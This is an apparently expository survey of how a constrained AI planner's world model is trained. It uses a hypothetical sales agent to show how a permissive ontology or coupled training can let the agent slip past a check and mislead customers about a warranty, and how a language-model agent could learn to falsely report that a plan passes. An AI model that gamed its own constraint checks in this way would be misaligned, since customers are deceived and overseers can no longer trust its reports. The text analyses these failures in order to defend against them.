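# Keeping the training of a world model separate from the aims of a planner bound by constraints

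## Why would a constrained planner gain from a different world model?

An artificial agent that plans ahead needs a way to predict the results of its possible actions and a way to choose among those actions. AI researchers call the predicting part a world model. They usually define it as a learned rule that takes the present state and an action and gives a probability for each next state. Applying the rule repeatedly produces a forecast for a whole plan. The choosing part, called the planner, uses the world model's predictions to search for actions that score well on an objective, such as money earned. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 works, calls the world model descriptive and the planner normative. It warns that conflating the two obscures the source of a failure, since a bad outcome may come from wrong predictions or from a wrong objective.

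Designers often want to rule out some plans no matter how well they score. A constraint does this by prohibiting things such as deception, coercion or injury. Unlike a penalty, it cannot be outweighed by a large enough gain. Let M(p) be the world model's description of a plan p, V(p) the plan's value, and C a check that returns 1 if the description violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. The planner looks for the plan with the highest V(p) among those with C(M(p)) = 0.

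C takes the description M(p) as its input because the plan has not happened yet at the time of the check. Proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI include this in their definition. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), the guarantee is that a system satisfies its safety specification with respect to a world model. The check therefore depends heavily on the model's ontology, meaning the set of variables and categories in which it describes the world. A constraint refers to some of these categories, such as temperatures, injuries or beliefs, and cannot be checked if the ontology lacks them.

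### A robot that could not see heat

Robotics already has examples of constrained planners gaining from a different world model. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax must not go above 72°C, and a classifier checked this using the world model's internal state. They trained one world model on colour video alone and another on colour and infrared video together. Over 20 trials, the safety filter built on the infrared-equipped model always lifted the pan in time, while the filter built on the colour-only model failed to 85% of the time. The constraint was the same in both cases, but the colour-only model had captured little about temperature.

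Ordinary accuracy figures showed the gap poorly. A simple classifier using the colour images correctly labelled the wax as safe or overheated 87% of the time, but its balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight, was only 0.626. The colour images carried an estimated 22% of the information needed to determine the label, compared with 80% for infrared.

A better classifier cannot recover information that the world model has discarded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves that a filter that reads only the model's internal state must classify an action the same way in any two situations that the model maps to the same state. If the action is safe in one and hazardous in the other, the filter is wrong about at least one of them. The paper uses recorded hazards to set its filter's threshold, so the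 missing information mostly makes the filter too cautious, and it refuses safe actions along with unsafe ones. Without such records for calibration, a filter could just as easily allow hazardous actions.

### The sales agent

A hypothetical sales agent sends messages to customers, and its objective is the value of the resulting sales. It is constrained not to cause a customer to believe anything that its own world model marks as false.

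This is a simplified definition of deception. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), one agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver does not believe it. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception without reference to intention, by whether a system's signals lead a receiver to form false beliefs and to act in ways that benefit the system. The sales agent's constraint also leaves out intention. Under any of these definitions, the check needs something in the model that represents what the customer believes.

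Now suppose the agent could plan with either of two world models. One, the belief model, has variables for what customers believe. The other, the response model, only links messages to purchases.

| | Belief model | Response model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive loss (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Value of the honest plan | 7 | 7 |
| Value of the misleading plan | 10 | 10 |
| Check on the misleading plan | violation | no violation |
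| Best permitted plan | honest, worth 7 | misleading, worth 10 |

Say the product has a one-year warranty, and the misleading plan words its message so that customers think the warranty lasts three years. The belief model predicts that the message will lead customers to believe this and that the belief will lead them to buy, and it marks the belief as false. The check returns a violation, so the planner discards the plan and chooses the best one left, which is worth 7. The response model predicts the purchase directly from the message. Its description of the plan contains no beliefs, so the check finds no false ones and returns "no violation". The planner then chooses the misleading plan, which is worth 10.

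Moving from the belief model to the response model is therefore worth 3 to this planner. It gains only because it is constrained. Without the constraint, it would pick the misleading plan under either model and gain nothing by switching. In general, the gain is the value of the best plan permitted under the new model minus the value of the best plan permitted under the old one. If the two models agree about values, the gain comes entirely from plans that the constraint forbade under the old model but permits under the new one. A permissive ontology is one under which a constraint, with its wording unchanged, forbids less than it was intended to.

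This fault is different from wishful forecasting. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes how an optimistic world model predicts benign outcomes for unsafe actions, so that the safety check built on it intervenes too late. Kim and colleagues saw something similar with a robot tilting an opaque bottle of rice. A colour-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for over half of the movements that caused one. That model could represent a spill but underestimated its probability, whereas the response model predicts sales correctly. The misleading plan does bring in 10, so comparing forecast revenue with actual revenue would never reveal the problem.

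One fix is to have the check fail closed, rejecting every plan when the model contains no belief variables. This is worth doing, and it would make the response model useless to the planner. But it only helps when belief variables are missing entirely. A model could keep a variable labelled "belief" and fill it in only from what customers explicitly write back. If a plan then misled a customer by implication, the model would record no false belief and the check would approve the plan.

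The response model also cannot be used to infer the customer's beliefs about the warranty terms from behaviour, at least as *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* defines belief. Under that definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it is false. Applying this test requires predicting how the customer would respond after seeing the actual terms, and the response model has no variable for them.

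### Two things that "incentive" can mean

Summarizing this as an incentive for the agent to use the response model conflates two claims that call for different remedies.

A learning rule adjusts or selects world models according to a score, and training pressure is its tendency to favour models that score better. Nothing in the system has to foresee or want the result. A more general version of the principle, from a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that AIs can be expected to have cognitive patterns that lead to behaviour that gets those patterns selected. In the sales case, if the score is predictive loss alone, the pressure favours the belief model by 0.02. If the planner's sales also help to shape the model (coupled training), the response model adds 3 more to the score, and the pressure can favour it instead.

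The other claim is about the planner's incentive, which is the gain it can expect from acting to change the world model. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) call this type of incentive an instrumental control incentive. Their test for one is whether the agent can influence its utility through a particular variable. Their example is a recommender system that picks posts to get clicks, where the posts also shift users' opinions. The test keeps the post at a default but gives the user the opinions that a different post would have produced. If the clicks change, the system can gain from influencing opinions.

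The same test works if we replace the user's opinions with the world model the agent will plan with next month. If the response model replaces the belief model and everything else stays fixed, next month's result rises from 7 to 10. The planner therefore stands to gain from any available action that makes this replacement more likely.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a small example of two predictive models that encode the same belief differently. One represents 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and the other represents it as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function that takes the pair as input will encourage opposite behaviour under the two models, even though the environment is the same. According to the paper, the model may change because the agent tampers with it or because it is trained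 further.

A planner's incentive to change its world model and training pressure on that model can each occur without the other. A planner that is a bare search routine, with no action that could affect its model, has no such incentive, but its engineers still apply training pressure if they keep whichever model goes with the best sales figures. Conversely, a model may be trained for accuracy alone on data that the planner helps to collect. The training score then doesn't include sales, but the planner may still gain by steering what the model learns.

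*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and it is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. In the paper's experiments, adding an outer loop that selects among learners could reveal an incentive that plain training had left hidden, even though the performance measure stayed the same. In the sales case, the 3-unit incentive is present as long as the constraint binds and a permissive model is possible, but designers can hope to control whether anything in the system responds to it.

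Insulation is meant to address training pressure. An insulated world model's training signal contains nothing about how well the planner does, so the 3 units cannot count in the response model's favour during training. A planner could still gain those units if it found another way to get them.

### Ontological crises

The worry about ontologies predates these systems and goes back to a short paper about goals rather than prohibitions, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). Programmers define an agent's goal in terms of the ontology it starts with. If the agent later adopts a more accurate ontology, the goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc's example is an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum description in which atoms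 are not fundamental and may not appear at all, it is no longer obvious which states it should prefer. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis and held that the agent must resolve it before it can plan towards its goals.

In the paper, de Blanc looks for a map φ from states of the new ontology to states of the old one. If the goal is a function U on the old states, the agent can score each new state by applying φ and then U. With a good map, each model can approximate the other's predictions. For example, translating a new state into the old ontology, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give an answer close to the new model's direct prediction. The two models should also agree, through the map, about what the agent will sense. De Blanc measures the mismatch with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution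 is from another, and searches for the map and approximate inverse that minimize the total.

In the trial case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then learns that there are five cells. The best map from ten runs matched the new right-hand end to the old one, so the agent kept its goal. The new middle cell had no single counterpart, and the map split it almost evenly, 0.503 to 0.496, between the two old middle cells.

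The split does no harm when the goal is at the end of the corridor. But if a constraint had forbidden one of the old middle cells, the new middle cell would be translated as "forbidden with probability about one half", and someone would have to decide how to apply the prohibition. De Blanc called the method ad hoc, limited to a certain class of ontologies and computationally intractable for large ones. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), from the University of Tartu, later argued that what people had treated as a single problem is really many problems, which differ in difficulty and need different methods.

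An agent whose constraint has lost its meaning can go on planning, with more plans to choose from and better results on its objective, whereas an agent whose goal has lost its meaning is stuck, and somebody will probably notice. The reason for the change in ontology also differs. De Blanc's agent adopts a new ontology because it is more accurate, but in the sales case the less accurate model is the profitable one. In de Blanc's case, the loss of meaning is an accidental result of learning. If the planner's success has any influence on which ontology the agent ends up with, the changes will tend to favor ontologies that improve the planner's results, including those in which the constraint has lost its meaning.

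### The proposed remedy

The remedy is to train the world model only for predictive accuracy and give the planner no influence over that training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes what is probably the strongest form of this remedy. The predictor's training objective and updates depend only on a fixed dataset and a prior. The paper calls such training consequence-invariant, because it never rewards, ranks or selects predictors, including successive versions, for what happens when their predictions are used. Any agency sits outside the predictor, in explicit code that people can audit, and a guardrail uses the predictor to block actions whose predicted risk of harm is too high.

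For the sales agent, a rule of this kind compares 0.50 with 0.52 and picks the belief model. The rule doesn't use the planner's payoffs of 10 and 7, so the misleading plan stays forbidden and the agent earns 7. This result depends on the example's numbers, which make the belief model the better predictor. Bengio and colleagues also state that their guarantees concern misalignment arising within the predictor, and that someone may still build the predictor into an agent. This leaves open how much of the danger the separation removes, and how a planner with no say in the training can still change the world model or profit from its faults.

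## What happens when the planner's success helps to train the world model?

A short calculation shows how little coupling it takes to change the sales agent's world model. Let ℓ(m) be the predictive loss of a world model m, and let V*(m) be the value of the best plan that passes the check when m supplies the descriptions. A simple coupled loss is

L(m) = ℓ(m) − λV*(m)

where λ sets how much the planner's value counts. When λ is zero, only accuracy matters. In the sales example, the belief model scores 0.50 − 7λ and the response model scores 0.52 − 10λ. The lower score wins, so the response model takes over once 3λ exceeds 0.02, which means a λ of about 0.007. At λ = 0.01 the scores are 0.43 and 0.42, and the agent ends up with the model that lets it mislead customers.

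The threshold is the accuracy lost divided by the value gained, so it falls as the gain grows. If the misleading plan were worth 300 more than the honest one, rather than 3 more, a λ of 0.00007 would be enough. If the two models predicted equally well, any positive λ would favor the permissive one. Without the constraint, both models receive the same 10λ, so the belief model scores higher at every λ.

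The outcome also depends on how the learning rule searches. The check returns 0 or 1, so small changes in the model's forecasts may not change the result until the description no longer includes the violation, at which point V* jumps from 7 to 10. Gradient descent adjusts a model by following slopes, and a jump has no slope to follow. A method that tries many variants and keeps the best scorers can find a model that omits the violation by chance. Gradient descent can also find such a model if designers replace the yes-or-no check with a smooth penalty on the probability of a violation.

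The control theorists Kumar and Becker proposed nearly the same loss in 1982, without a constraint, to fix a problem with accuracy-only training. An agent that plans with its most likely model keeps doing whatever that model rates best. If the model underrates some other action, the agent never tries it and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. The estimate therefore leans towards models with smaller rewards, as Kumar explains in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2020). Kumar and Becker's method adds a term α(t)J to the model's log-likelihood after t observations, where J is the reward attainable under the model. *Maximize to Explore* (2023) likewise picks the hypothesis that maximizes value minus a multiple of its loss on past data, and *Optimistic World Models* (2026) builds on the 1982 method for deep reinforcement learning.

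In the 1982 scheme, α(t) grows without limit but more slowly than t, so the bias shrinks relative to the evidence. The ratio α(t)/t corresponds to λ. If α(t) is the square root of t, the ratio drops below the sales agent's threshold after 22,500 observations, and the learning rule returns to the belief model. This only works if the data keep favouring the belief model by 0.02 per observation. If both models fit the data equally well, the bias determines which one the rule chooses, however small the bias gets.

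### Why accuracy alone disappoints engineers

Most engineers who use the planner's success to help train the world model want better control. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, it fits a world model to its experience and uses that model to plan. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the fitting step maximizes likelihood while the planning step maximizes reward, and that success at the first does not guarantee success at the second. They examined 1,000 world models for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for a simulated runner called the half cheetah. Models that were more accurate on recordings of expert behaviour tended to earn more reward, but accuracy on data covering the whole range of situations showed no clear relationship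 to reward.

One of their experiments resembles the sales case. They took a pole-balancing model with which the planner earned a reward of 176 and used an evolutionary search to adjust its last layer, about 1% of the parameters. They set the search to lower the planner's reward, with a large penalty for any drop in likelihood, which amounts to the coupled loss with the sign of λ reversed. Reward fell to 98 while likelihood slightly improved. Models of equal measured accuracy can therefore lead a planner to very different results, which leaves plenty of room for a term based on those results to affect which model training produces. The experiment doesn't show how much a search in the other direction could gain for a planner held back by a constraint.

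Lambert and colleagues also tried a milder remedy, giving more weight to prediction errors near a known good trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good trajectory beforehand. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) still called the best way to learn the model an unresolved question. A later thesis, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), describes the two objectives as "neither fully aligned nor fully separable".

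### Models that keep only what affects value

A world model of limited size cannot represent everything, so one response is to use its capacity for whatever planning uses. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) made this precise. To evaluate a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, a planner repeatedly computes r + γv(s′), the immediate reward plus the value of the next state discounted by a factor γ, averaged over what may happen. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if this calculation gives the same result under both models for every policy and value function in the set, even if the models differ in every other way.

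Requiring a model to match the true one on more policies and functions shrinks the set of acceptable models until only the true one remains. Before that point, the acceptable models can still differ widely. With 10 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities have 360 free dimensions. By Grimm and colleagues' bound, a model that gives correct results for all four actions on five independent value functions can still vary in up to 200 of them.

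For the sales agent, both models forecast the 7 and the 10 correctly, so a loss based on value equivalence would not distinguish between them. The pressure against modelling beliefs is therefore weaker than under the coupled loss at the start of the section, which favours the response model. But belief variables take up capacity, and they do not reduce a value-equivalence loss if the model can predict sales without them. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that such models can disregard aspects of the environment unrelated to the task of interest. If the constraint is not part of the reward, whatever it protects counts as unrelated. Designers could add "the customer holds a false belief" to the list of functions that the model must get right, provided they have data on what customers believe.

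The best-known system of this kind is DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). It first turns the board or screen into a hidden state, a list of numbers. A learned function then uses a hidden state and a possible action to predict the reward and the next hidden state. Another function estimates the likely best moves and the expected value from a hidden state. The planner searches a tree of these imagined futures and picks a move.

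Training runs the model five steps along a recorded game and adds up its errors in predicting reward, value and policy. The planner's own search supplies the policy targets and, in Atari games, part of the value targets. The loss has no term that requires the hidden state to match the real state of the game or to contain enough information to redraw the screen. A constraint on what is on the screen is therefore not guaranteed to refer to anything in the hidden state.

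MuZero's model is less reliable than its extremely strong play suggests. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports on 30 agents trained on a pole-balancing task, 30 on a lunar-landing task and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. It compares the value that each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the value the sequence actually produced. Predictions were worse for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Without the learned preferences that steer the search towards familiar moves, planning with the model still partly worked for pole balancing but failed completely in the other two environments. This is a problem for a safety check, which has to be right about plans the agent has rarely or never carried out.

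Other designs couple the planner and the world model more loosely. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) trains a robot-control model with a loss that has terms for predicting reward, value and the next hidden state, all of which shape what the hidden state contains. But the objective that trains the policy to seek high value updates only the policy, so training pushes the model to predict value accurately without directly pushing it to predict higher values.

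Robotics researchers have since moved towards tighter integration. Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, survey systems that both predict future states and generate actions, often in one learning process. They argue that separate parts produce a mismatch between realistic prediction and useful control, though they grant that modular designs are easier to inspect and debug. Joint training of this sort need not reward success, because a model can learn to imitate recorded actions regardless of the reward they earned. Chu and colleagues also define a world model's value by the quality of the decisions it makes possible. That is a natural way to judge a useful tool, but it is risky as a training signal if some of the highest-reward decisions are forbidden.

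### Optimism by design

A stronger form of coupling trains the model and the policy to maximize the same quantity. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) derives one that is a lower bound on the logarithm of the true expected return (total discounted reward). Up to constants, each step contributes the logarithm of the task reward plus log(p/q), where p is the real probability of the next state and q is the model's. The log(p/q) term penalizes imagined steps that are unlikely in the real environment. The algorithm estimates this term with a classifier trained to tell real steps from imagined ones.

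Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the model which maximizes this objective is generally not the true one. If p(τ) is the real probability of a course of events τ and R(τ) is its return, the optimal model assigns τ a probability proportional to p(τ)R(τ). Suppose an action leads to a return of 9 or 1 with equal probability. The true model gives the return of 9 a probability of 50%, but the optimal model gives it 90%. The optimal model still assigns zero probability to outcomes that can't happen, so in a fully deterministic environment the bias disappears, at least in theory.

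The experiments showed this optimism. In a 10-by-10 grid where random noise pushed the agent in all directions equally, the learned model predicted that the noise would push it towards the goal. The agent solved the task faster than one that learned with the correct model. In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a puck, the model predicted that the puck would slide towards the arm before the arm had touched it. The physics was deterministic, but the neural network could not represent it exactly, and its remaining uncertainty allowed the bias.

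The objective's guarantee does not cover the version used on the robotic tasks. Penalizing the policy for unrealistic steps discouraged exploration and hurt performance, so Eysenbach and colleagues dropped that penalty but kept the new objective for the model. Even so, in a drawer-opening task their method's value estimates were more accurate and stable than those of MBPO, a standard method that trains its model for likelihood. They suspect that the MBPO policy had learned to exploit errors in its model.

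The formula implies that an optimistic model tightens constraints when violations raise the planner's return and loosens them when violations lower it. Say a customer misreads an ambiguous message half the time, and spends 9 after misreading it and 1 otherwise. The optimistic model then puts the chance of a misreading at 90%, which makes a check for deception stricter. Now say a robot has a 50% chance of breaking something, and the resulting delay cuts its return from 9 to 1. The model puts the chance of breakage at 10%, so a check that tolerates up to 20% approves the plan. By contrast, the coupled loss at the start of the section credits only the value of plans that pass the check, so in both cases it favours models that fail to predict profitable violations.

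In the experiments by Lambert, Grimm, Eysenbach and their colleagues, and in those with MuZero, the planner had no constraint to check against its model. The results support two parts of the worry, that coupled models can drop information the objective does not need and that some learn to predict better outcomes than actually occur. They could not have shown a model shifting to loosen a constraint, because such a shift brings a gain only when a constraint binds. That part of the worry is derived from the coupled loss, not from these experiments. A direct test would train the same model and planner with and without a binding constraint, and check whether the variables that the constraint uses become less accurate only when it binds.

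### Language-model agents

MuZero and its relatives have an identifiable world model, but an agent built on a language model usually has a single network whose weights both store what it learned about the world from predicting text and choose its next message or command. Developers often train such agents further by reinforcement learning on outcomes, in which the agent attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and an update makes the outputs from high-scoring attempts more likely. Coupling is the default because the update changes shared weights and so can alter the network's predictions along with its choices. Developers may add a penalty for drifting too far from the original network, which acts somewhat like the predictive loss in the coupled formula, but the planner's success still influences the trained network.

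Suppose the sales agent is such a network, and we check each plan by asking it whether the plan will leave a customer with a false belief. If training rewards only sales from plans that passed, the network gets more reward for answering "no" about a profitable, misleading plan than for answering "yes". Training could produce this false "no" by degrading the network's knowledge of how customers read warranty messages, or by leaving that knowledge intact and teaching the network to give whatever answer lets the plan pass.

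The check's records would look the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers could ask the network to forecast how customers will answer a quiz about the warranty, with no sale depending on the forecast, and then compare the forecast with the customers' real answers. Accurate forecasts would suggest that only the reporting had changed, and engineers might then recover the knowledge by asking differently or by examining the network's internal activity. If the forecasts had also become worse, the engineers would need another source for the knowledge, such as a copy of the network saved before the outcome training.

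### What giving up coupling costs

The performance lost to insulation depends on how good a model designers can get without it. Grimm and colleagues measured this loss by collecting data from random actions, fitting one model for likelihood and another for value equivalence, and testing the policies that each produced. In a four-room maze and a catching game, the value-equivalent models did better in every comparison, and their advantage was largest when the models had the least capacity. According to their theory, capacity matters because the true model is value equivalent for every planner. If a model class contains the true model, training for likelihood on enough data can find a model that suits every planner.

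Board games come close to that ideal. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, plans with the exact rules of the game, which its programmers supply and which do not change when it wins or loses. MuZero, which learned its own model, matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. AlphaZero therefore lost little, if anything, by having no influence over its world model.

When designers can't supply a perfect model, coupled systems have done well. MuZero reached a median of 2,041% of human performance over 57 Atari games and beat the best earlier model-based system in all of them. TD-MPC2 did better overall on 104 control tasks than several rivals, including DreamerV3, which uses a generative world model. But it is hard to tell how much the coupling contributed, because these systems differ from their competitors in much more than the training signal. Eysenbach and colleagues ran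 a cleaner comparison by changing only the model update in MBPO. Their version performed about equally on three locomotion tasks and better on four tasks with a robotic hand. However, they thought the likely reason for the improvement was that their model was more accurate, which would not be a benefit of coupling as such.

Once a constraint binds, performance figures are harder to interpret, because part of a coupled system's lead may come from violating it. In the sales example, the whole lead would come from misleading customers.

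## How do existing designs keep the world model and the planner apart?

Most environments don't come with explicit rules like those AlphaZero's programmers wrote down. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that designers still supply a comparable explicit model of the agent's environment, and that a separate program check the agent's proposed actions against it. Other designs learn the world model from data and rely on the training procedure to prevent the planner from influencing it.

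### A model, a specification and a verifier

A guaranteed-safe system has three parts besides the agent. The world model predicts the effects of the agent's outputs. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier is an algorithm that determines to what extent the agent satisfies the specification.

The paper's Definition 3.1 sets a condition on each part. The specification must encode society's risk criteria, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee relative to the world model, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, should include too much rather than too little.

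The condition on the world model rules out the sales agent's response model, which leaves out customers' beliefs, but the verifier does not enforce that condition. In the formal definition, a specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π and a world model m. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. Nothing in this version compares m with the world. The set of possible world states is also fixed before any model is considered, and every candidate model makes predictions over that set, so whoever writes down the set chooses the ontology for all of them.

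Engineers distinguish verification from validation. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines verification by the question "did I build the system right?" and validation by "did I build the right system?" Making sure that the states include customers' beliefs is validation, which a proof about the agent does not provide.

Designers can err on the side of inclusion by having the formal world model return a set of one or more probability distributions for each state and action. They can then include possibilities without having to say how likely each one is, and the verifier must check the agent against every distribution in the set. Suppose nobody knows whether a customer will read an ambiguous message as promising one year of warranty or three. If the model allows both readings, the message fails the check, even if most customers would have understood it correctly.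 The method accounts for uncertainty about the values of variables in the model, but not for variables that the designers left out.

Specifications can also require the ontology to cover a lot. An appendix to the paper sketches a definition of harm in which an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below a default level and some alternative would have caused a better one. If the customer's default welfare is 0.5, the misleading message leaves them at 0.4, and the honest message would have left them at 0.6, then the misleading message is harmful. To establish this, a model must include the customer's welfare, the default level and the result of the message the agent did not send, none of which are in a model of purchases.

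### Who chooses the variables?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks six ways of getting a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. It does not cover who picks the variables or whether the agent has a say, so the last two columns give answers inferred from its descriptions.

| Level | World model | Who or what chooses the ontology | Could the checked agent take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
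| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | Nobody explicitly | Yes, the assumptions are part of its own training |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The learning rule | Yes, if the two share data or training |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it takes human-made models seriously enough | The learning rule, with human models as a test | Yes, if it helps to write the candidates |
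| 3 | Causal models, perhaps machine-generated, that experts audit in full | Experts, who accept or reject proposals | Only through proposals that pass the audit |
| 4 | Models proven to be sound abstractions of physical laws | The modellers, within what the proof allows | Only through proposals that pass the proof |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The specification's writers | No |

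The ranking mostly concerns how far people can trust a model's predictions, and a higher level does not necessarily mean a better ontology. A level 4 model is sound if its predictions allow for everything that the underlying physics could produce. A model that tracks only purchases could pass this test and still omit beliefs. The paper makes the related point that a molecule's toxicity to people depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply.

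Large language models could write world models as probabilistic programs, which the paper places at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on the audit. This approach could let the agent influence the world model. The definition separates the roles of agent, model and verifier, but the paper deliberately leaves open how the agent was produced, and no condition stops the agent or a copy of it from drafting the model. Designers who want a world model insulated from the agent have to add that requirement themselves.

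### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding one attempt to build such a system. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand the consequences of an autonomous agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits. David Dalrymple, a lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, was the programme's first director. ARIA divided the work into three parts: a formal language and platform for world models, machine learning, and applications. In the machine-learning part, frontier AI would help experts model complex real-world dynamics.

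The programme has since moved away from the gatekeeper. In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning work. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that he now expected many of the needed capabilities to arrive without a dedicated team. Nora Ammann, who has succeeded him as director, reports in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million set aside for this work went to the tools instead, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely.

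ARIA also dropped the second phase of its planned applications in physical systems. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, attributes this to AI progress, which had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not become openly available. In September 2026, ARIA opened a rolling call for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks the results. The programme has a total budget of £59 million and is due to end in late 2027.

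The ontology is much easier to choose for software. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a guaranteed translation of code from one language to another, where the world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a list of what an attacker can do. The programming language largely determines what counts as a state, and nobody has to decide how to represent a customer's beliefs.

Ammann describes a "meta-ontology", a common formal substrate for expressing and combining specialised modelling languages, from differential equations to electronic circuits. This would let modellers express more, but they would still face the harder problem of deciding what to include. AI agents and human experts would write world models together. Ammann accepts that trust would then rest on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people must audit, and lists the reliability of the AI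 helpers as an open question.

If the same AI system helps to write both the plan and the world model, the two may share blind spots. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this problem "common-mode failure" when a model and the component it evaluates share representations and data. They hold that a world model's evaluation of a policy counts as evidence only if the model is sufficiently independent of that policy.

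### Dreamer, loss by loss

The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, learn their world models from experience. The model compresses each observation into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. Two other networks learn from the model's imagined futures: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Together these do the planner's work. In the second version, from 2020, the world model's loss has four terms:

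L = L_observation + L_reward + L_continuation + βL_state

The observation term measures the error in reconstructing the image from the internal state. The reward and continuation terms measure the error in predicting the recorded reward and whether the episode continues. The last term, with weight β, measures the gap between the state predicted before the new image arrives and the state inferred after it. Reducing this gap mainly improves the prediction, but it also moves the inferred state slightly towards what was predictable, which makes the model less likely to store details it cannot predict. Gradients from all four terms reach the world model.

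The training procedure holds the world model fixed while the actor and critic learn, so their gradients do not change it. In the first Dreamer, the gradient of predicted value does travel back through the imagined steps, because the actor needs it to learn which actions would help, but the update changes only the actor. If the update also changed the model, the model could raise the predicted value by forecasting better outcomes, which is a form of the coupled training described earlier.

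Dreamer's world model is still not strictly insulated, because recorded rewards are part of its training signal. But, as with TD-MPC2, the loss depends on a forecast's accuracy, not its size. If the misleading plan brings in 10, a forecast of 10 has a squared error of 0 and a forecast of 12 has a squared error of 4. Since the belief model and the response model forecast the same sales, the reward term does not favor either.

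Reward prediction affects which information the model keeps. When capacity is short, a detail that helps to predict both images and reward has an advantage over one that only helps with images. The model will therefore keep a customer's belief only if it shows up in the data. Customers who think their warranty lasts three years will complain when a repair is refused in the second year, so representing what they believe helps a model predict their messages. If the agent's records end at the sale, representing the belief doesn't help. MuZero has no observation term, so even the later complaints would influence what it learns only if they affected reward, value or the choice of moves. In Wang and colleagues' terms, an internal state can be sufficient for the task without being sufficient for safety.

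Dreamer's actor also gathers the experience that later trains the model, so it influences which situations the model learns about. Once trained, the actor picks actions without predicting their outcomes, so there is no predicted plan to reject for violating a constraint. Wang and colleagues note that a policy trained this way can keep biases from imagined experience even after it stops using the model.

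### SafeDreamer and the cost signal

SafeDreamer, which Huang, Ji and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a cost predictor to the world model in this design. A cost is a signal that the environment gives when the agent does something forbidden, such as hitting an obstacle. One version of SafeDreamer plans as it acts. It samples many action sequences, uses the model to predict the total reward and cost of each, and keeps those whose cost is within a budget. It ranks these by reward and samples again around the best. If too few sequences are within the budget, it ranks by lowest cost instead.

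This is close to the constrained planner in the sales example. Other versions of SafeDreamer use a penalty whose weight adjusts as costs exceed or fall below the budget, which is not a constraint in the sense used here.

Errors in predicting cost also train the world model, which is desirable here because keeping information about hazards now directly lowers the loss. But cost prediction cannot supply information that the sensors miss. In the wax experiment, an extra loss term would not have made up for the missing infrared camera.

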